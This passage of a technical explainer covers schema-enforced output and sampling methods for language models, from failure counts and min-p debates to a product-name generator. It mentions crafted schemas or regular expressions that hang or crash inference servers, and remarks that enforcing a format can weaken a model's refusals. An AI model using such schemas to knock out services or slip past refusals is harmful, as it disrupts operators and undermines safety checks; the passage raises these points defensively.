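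Most of that drop occurred because all three providers rejected the résumé schema as unsupported or too complex. Without enforcement, 26 of the 42 résumé replies had been valid, so the rejection accounts for 26 of the 30 lost replies. Some results improved with enforcement. On research papers, which contain long lists of references, GPT-5.2's share of correct fields rose from 6.2% to 51.0%.

GPT-5's score on the loan agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% when the schema was enforced. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may leave the model less capacity to attend to the document. This seems unlikely, because a separate program handles the grammar and the model does the same computation with or without it. There were only ten loan agreements, so two failed replies would produce a drop of about this size.

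The schema for financial reports has 369 fields, and a complete record takes about 24,400 tokens. No model produced a single valid record for it, with or without enforcement. Across all the schemas, the 103 failures without enforcement had these causes:

| Cause | Failures | Would a mask prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reply | 41 | Depends on why the reply was empty |
| Extra comma before a closing bracket | 31 | Yes |
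| Document over the provider's page limit | 20 | No |
| Truncated record | 9 | No |
| Input too long for the model | 2 | No |

At least 31 of these failures would therefore have occurred even with a perfect engine. The natural remedy for a very large schema is to split it, for example into separate requests for the balance sheet and the cash flow. Each request then has a shorter record and a smaller grammar, but the model has to read the document again each time. The parts may also disagree, so the software should check totals that appear in more than one part. Ferguson and colleagues recommend research on splitting but did not test it. Newer models may do better, but a better model doesn't help if the provider rejects the schema.

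### Schemas from untrusted users

A server compiles every schema it receives, so whoever writes the schema controls how much work the server does. If each of 24 optional fields doubled the number of states in the grammar, together they would multiply it by almost 17 million. Commercial services limit this work by capping compilation time, at about 90 seconds on Amazon's service.

Until July 2026, vLLM had no such time limit for regular expressions. OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that one request with a crafted pattern could indefinitely hang a worker, the process that runs the model. It rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. Version 0.24.0 fixed the flaw for the XGrammar and Outlines engines. A month later, OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026) reported the same gap in a third engine, lm-format-enforcer, and vLLM fixed it in version 0.26.0.

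Malformed schemas can also cause crashes. In May 2025, OSV's *GHSA-9hcf-v7m4-6m2j* (2025) reported that an invalid regular expression or JSON schema could bring down the vLLM server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2023* (2026) reported that a single request with malformed fields in a tool definition could crash a worker.

Other flaws were in XGrammar itself. OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) describes a version that processed grammars of more than 100,000 characters so slowly that an attacker could use them to block a service. AVID, a database of vulnerabilities in AI systems, lists a second flaw. The cache of compiled grammars had no size limit, so many small requests with different schemas could fill the server's memory. XGrammar's developers have fixed both.

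This risk arises when a service lets customers supply their own schemas, patterns or tool definitions. Such a service should keep its software up to date, limit the size of schemas and the time allowed to compile them, and compile them in a separate process so that a crash does not stop the model. A help desk that always uses the same three labels is not at risk if its customers can only send messages. Other services that need only a few formats can avoid the problem by offering a fixed list of schemas.

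Schemas can also leak information. Anthropic stores compiled schemas separately from messages, without the protections it gives to health data in messages. A clinic should therefore not list patients' names as the allowed values of a field.

Enforcing a format can also weaken a model's refusals, so a service that accepts schemas from outside sources needs safety checks that do not depend on the model refusing.

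## Low variance against variety and creativity

The methods described so far are meant to make a model's replies consistent. That suits a ticket label, which has one right answer, but some structured tasks have many good answers. Suppose a shop uses a model to name a folding travel kettle. If greedy decoding returns "SwiftBoil" on every run, the answer is repeatable and valid, but the shop has no other names to choose from.

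### Variety without creativity

Variety is a property of a set of acceptable answers, while creativity is a property of a single answer, which has to be both new and good. A model can show either without the other. It might return the same brilliant name every time, or twenty different names that are all dull.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures variety with the entropy $H$ of the valid answers. The effective number of answers, $e^H$, is 3 when three answers are equally common and close to 1 when one dominates. The paper reports the share of valid answers separately, because randomness can increase variety while lowering that share.

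For the kettle, suppose the model gives "SwiftBoil" a probability of 0.70, "PackKettle" 0.20 and "Emberfold" 0.08. The remaining 0.02 is spread evenly over 200 unusable strings. As before, the numbers are invented and each name counts as one token.

| Temperature | "SwiftBoil" | "PackKettle" | "Emberfold" | Unusable | Effective number of usable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.2 |
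| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 2.7 |

At a temperature of 2, the usable names are almost evenly mixed, but more than half of the replies are unusable. Each bad string is still rare, but there are 200 of them, and a high temperature multiplies the smallest probabilities the most. "Emberfold" is no more likely than it was at temperature 1. The temperature also does not affect whether it is a good name or whether another shop already uses it.

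### Why greedy text repeats itself

Greedy decoding repeats its output from run to run, and in longer texts it can also repeat itself within a single reply. A phrase that has already appeared becomes more likely to appear again. Once that phrase is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding picks it, which makes the next repetition even more likely. Sampling can escape this loop because it sometimes picks a different continuation. If the chance of another repetition stays at 0.5, five more in a row happen only about 3% of the time. The endless line breaks in JSON records are the same kind of loop.

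As Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stochastic CHAOS*, Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2020 that greedy decoding and beam search often produce repetitive, degenerate text. To fix this, they proposed top-p sampling, which excludes the long tail of unlikely tokens and samples from the rest. They found that its output was closer to human text in both variety and quality.

### Top-p and min-p

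Top-p can fail at high temperatures. In the kettle example, at a sampling temperature of 2, the three usable names have a total probability of 0.44. With $p = 0.95$, top-p therefore also keeps about 180 of the 200 unusable strings.

Min-p sampling sets its threshold as a fraction of the most likely token's probability. With a setting of 0.1, it keeps every token at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one. Here the threshold is 0.023, so min-p keeps all three names and removes all the unusable strings. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.9, the threshold would rise to 0.09.

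Part of this advantage comes from the order of the steps. If the decoder applies top-p at temperature 1 and flattens the probabilities afterwards, top-p keeps only the same three names as min-p and gives the same result.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reported that people rated its output higher than top-p's for both quality and variety, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the evidence and disagreed:

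- The published comparison left out a third of the human scores, those for plain sampling with only a temperature setting.
- Of 12 comparisons between min-p and the other methods, 5 favored min-p significantly before correction for multiple tests, and 1 did afterwards.
- In written comments, more participants preferred plain sampling than min-p.
- On school arithmetic problems, min-p did about as well as the other methods when each got the same amount of tuning. The reanalysis took about 6,000 GPU-hours.

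Min-p's developers then ran a second human study, with more reading time, a full story instead of three paragraphs, and temperature applied before the cutoff instead of after it. Min-p scored best in some high-temperature conditions, but it scored lower there than it did at lower temperatures. Someone who can choose the temperature would therefore gain little from min-p.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the methods at their best settings, considering only settings that gave at least 80% valid output. They scored variety by how much the answers differed in meaning. Top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, scored 0.33 and min-p scored 0.29. Top-p scored 0.25, the same as using no cutoff. The spread around each average was at least 0.11, so the ranking is uncertain. When they instead limited the first two tokens of the reply to ones a judge model had marked as valid, the score rose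 to 0.40.

Probability cutoffs discard some good answers because valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the tail. If a good answer such as "Emberfold" had a probability of 0.0001, the same as each unusable string, no cutoff could keep it and remove them.

### Why aligned models vary little even at high temperature

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. This stage, often called alignment, tends to make its answers less varied. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) traces much of this loss of variety to the preference data, because the people who compare answers tend to favor familiar ones.

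A small, consistent preference can make one answer dominate. Suppose three names are equally likely before alignment, and training raises the score of one by 3. Its probability rises from 0.33 to 0.91. Doubling the temperature lowers it only to 0.69, and no finite temperature makes the three equal again. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso in Chile when asked for a random city.

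They also prove a limit on what temperature can do. Suppose a token's probability falls by a constant factor with each step down the ranking, and the valid tokens rank first. To keep the first invalid token rare, the factor has to be steep, which makes the lower-ranked valid tokens rare too. If nearly all outputs must be valid, the effective number of answers, as a share of all valid ones, is at most about

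$$\frac{1}{2^m}$$

where $m$ is the number of positions with more than one valid token. With ten such positions, the model effectively covers less than a thousandth of the valid answers. Real distributions only roughly fit these assumptions, but in tests with random digits the trade-off did get worse as the sequences got longer.

### The same ideas from different models

Asking several models instead of one may not add much variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended chatbot requests from users and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models, at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They converted the answers to vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. With min-p at a temperature of 2, 61.2%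 of pairs still exceeded 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the sameness. *Artificial Hivemind* uses answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, with a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Some of the effect remains, since 61.2% is still two to three times that share.

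In the best-known example, metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. In a later test of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river, and the rest were scattered over many other images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

Neither study can show whether models vary less than people do, because neither includes human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. The cause of the similarity between models is also unsettled, though Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or training on other models' output.

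### Asking for several answers at once

Alignment concentrates probability on a single answer, so Zhang and colleagues ask the model for a set of answers. For example, they ask for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. Software then draws one joke at random, weighted by those probabilities. In creative writing, they report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as with a direct request, without a loss of factual accuracy or safety.

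If the model lists five kettle names with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, two names drawn from the list with those probabilities match 22.5% of the time. Two direct requests for a name at temperature 1 would match 54% of the time. The listed probabilities are the model's own estimates, so they may be poorly calibrated. A shop that only wants variety can ignore them and choose among the names with equal probability.

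The list may matter more than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using questions that have many. With up to 100 answers allowed, the plain request covered 92.4% of the possible answers with Llama 8B and 92.8% with GPT-4o, compared with 89.3% and 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Much of the gap came from placing the request in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message. When the placement was the same, adding probabilities helped Llama and had mixed effects on GPT-4o.

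Rewording the request also increases variety, though by how much depends on the measure. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings on 12 topics and 15 models. Asking the model to answer as a poet known for surprising images raised one measure of the spread of a single model's answer vectors from 17.4 to 28.9. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers about doubled. The wording may therefore have varied more than the ideas.

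Developers with access to a model's weights can also restore some layers of an aligned model to their earlier state. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), the restored model gave more varied answers to open-ended questions than the aligned model did, even when both used Verbalized Sampling.

### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and that greedy decoding hides most of what it can do. They compared greedy decoding with several samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7:

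| Task | Greedy decoding | Several samples |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling reworded sentences, share of original accuracy kept (Claude) | 79–82% | 85–91%, vote of 10 |
| Sentiment and sarcasm, accuracy (most open models) | 8–22 points lower | Vote of 16 |
| Summaries that meet every instruction (Llama 3) | 48% | 64%, best of 8 |
| Reasoning problems solved (DeepSeek-R1-Distill) | 67% | 82%, any of 16 correct |

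This evidence is weaker than it looks. The plot of labelling accuracy against the number of samples is marked "Placeholder", and the caption of the reasoning table refers to "simulated values", so some of the numbers may not be measurements. The reasoning score counts a problem as solved if any one sample is right, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which sample is right. The software chose the best of eight summaries using the same scores later used to evaluate the result, including a comparison with a human reference that a working system would not have.

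The labelling result also has limited relevance to a schema with one-token labels, where a vote only approximates greedy decoding.

Their argument about safety testing is stronger. If a harmful reply has a probability of 1%, a test with greedy decoding will usually miss it, but a test that draws 16 samples will produce it at least once about 15% of the time. A product that samples its replies or lets users regenerate them therefore needs tests that sample too. In a product that uses greedy decoding, the unlikely reply would rarely reach a user, though a slightly different prompt could make it the most likely one.

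### Audit and replay

A company that refuses a refund may later have to show how its software reached that decision. If the reply changed because the server was busy, the variation makes the decision harder to explain without revealing anything useful about the model's uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues accept that debugging, regression tests and some audits need exact repeatability, but they object to making it the default.

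Much of the disagreement disappears because repeatability doesn't require greedy decoding. A developer can sample 16 replies, take a vote and recover all 16 later, either from recorded seeds on a batch-invariant server or from stored copies on a commercial service. The developer can then see how divided the samples were, which a single greedy reply would not show. This requires 16 times as much generation.

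### What a schema does to variety

A closed list limits the output to its entries. If the kettle schema allowed only three names, no temperature or prompt could produce a fourth. In a free-text field, the mask allows nearly every token, so it barely changes the model's probabilities. Names can therefore vary even when the record's structure is fixed, although asking for a format can lower the quality of the writing.

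When the valid answers are known, a schema also makes high temperatures safer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random US state. A cutoff that used only the number of valid tokens at each step gave perfect validity and variety, while ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p did not. A schema that lists the states gives the decoder more information, because it identifies which tokens are valid.

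Even at a very high temperature, a model may choose unevenly from a list. The 50 US states have 45 different first words, since four begin with "New", two with "North" and two with "South". If each first word is one token and the temperature makes them equally likely, the model picks Ohio 2.2% of the time but New York only about 0.6%. If the task is to choose evenly from a known list, the software calling the model should make the choice instead.

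### A product-name generator

Suppose the shop needs a record with three fields: a product number, a category and a name. The category must be "travel", "kitchen" or "garden", and the name can be any text. The product number is already in the shop's database, so the software should copy it from there rather than have the model generate it.

For the kettle, suppose the model gives "travel", the right category, a probability of 0.8 and "kitchen" 0.2. If the shop samples 20 whole records at temperature 1, about four will have the wrong category, and all 20 will be right only about 1% of the time. With greedy decoding, every category will be right but every name will be "SwiftBoil". The two fields need different settings:

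| Setting | Commercial service | Private server |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | One value per call, if the model accepts it | Can change from field to field |
| Seed | Per call, if the service offers one | Per call or per field |
| Allowed values and types | Per field | Per field |
| Instructions | Per call, plus key names for each field | The same |
| Number of names | Several calls, or a list in one record | The same |

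On a private server, the engine tracks which field the model is writing, so the decoder can pick the category greedily and switch to sampling for the name. On a commercial service, the shop can get the same effect with two calls, one that returns the category at temperature zero and another that returns only names, with the category in its prompt. If the category came after the name in a single record, a different name could change the category.

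Sampling one name per call would still be wasteful, because with the probabilities above, 20 calls at temperature 1 would return only about three different usable names. Asking for 20 names in one call, using a schema with a list of names, is more efficient and also works with models that ignore the temperature setting. To vary the lists between calls, the software can add a randomly chosen style, such as "playful" or "technical", to the prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a related prompting method, String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings as a source of variation.

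The schema can't check whether a name is good or already in use. The software can remove duplicates and names that appear in a list of existing products, and a person can choose from what remains. If the shop stores the full list of generated names, the random style and the final choice, it can later show where the name came from, even if the model never produces the same list again.
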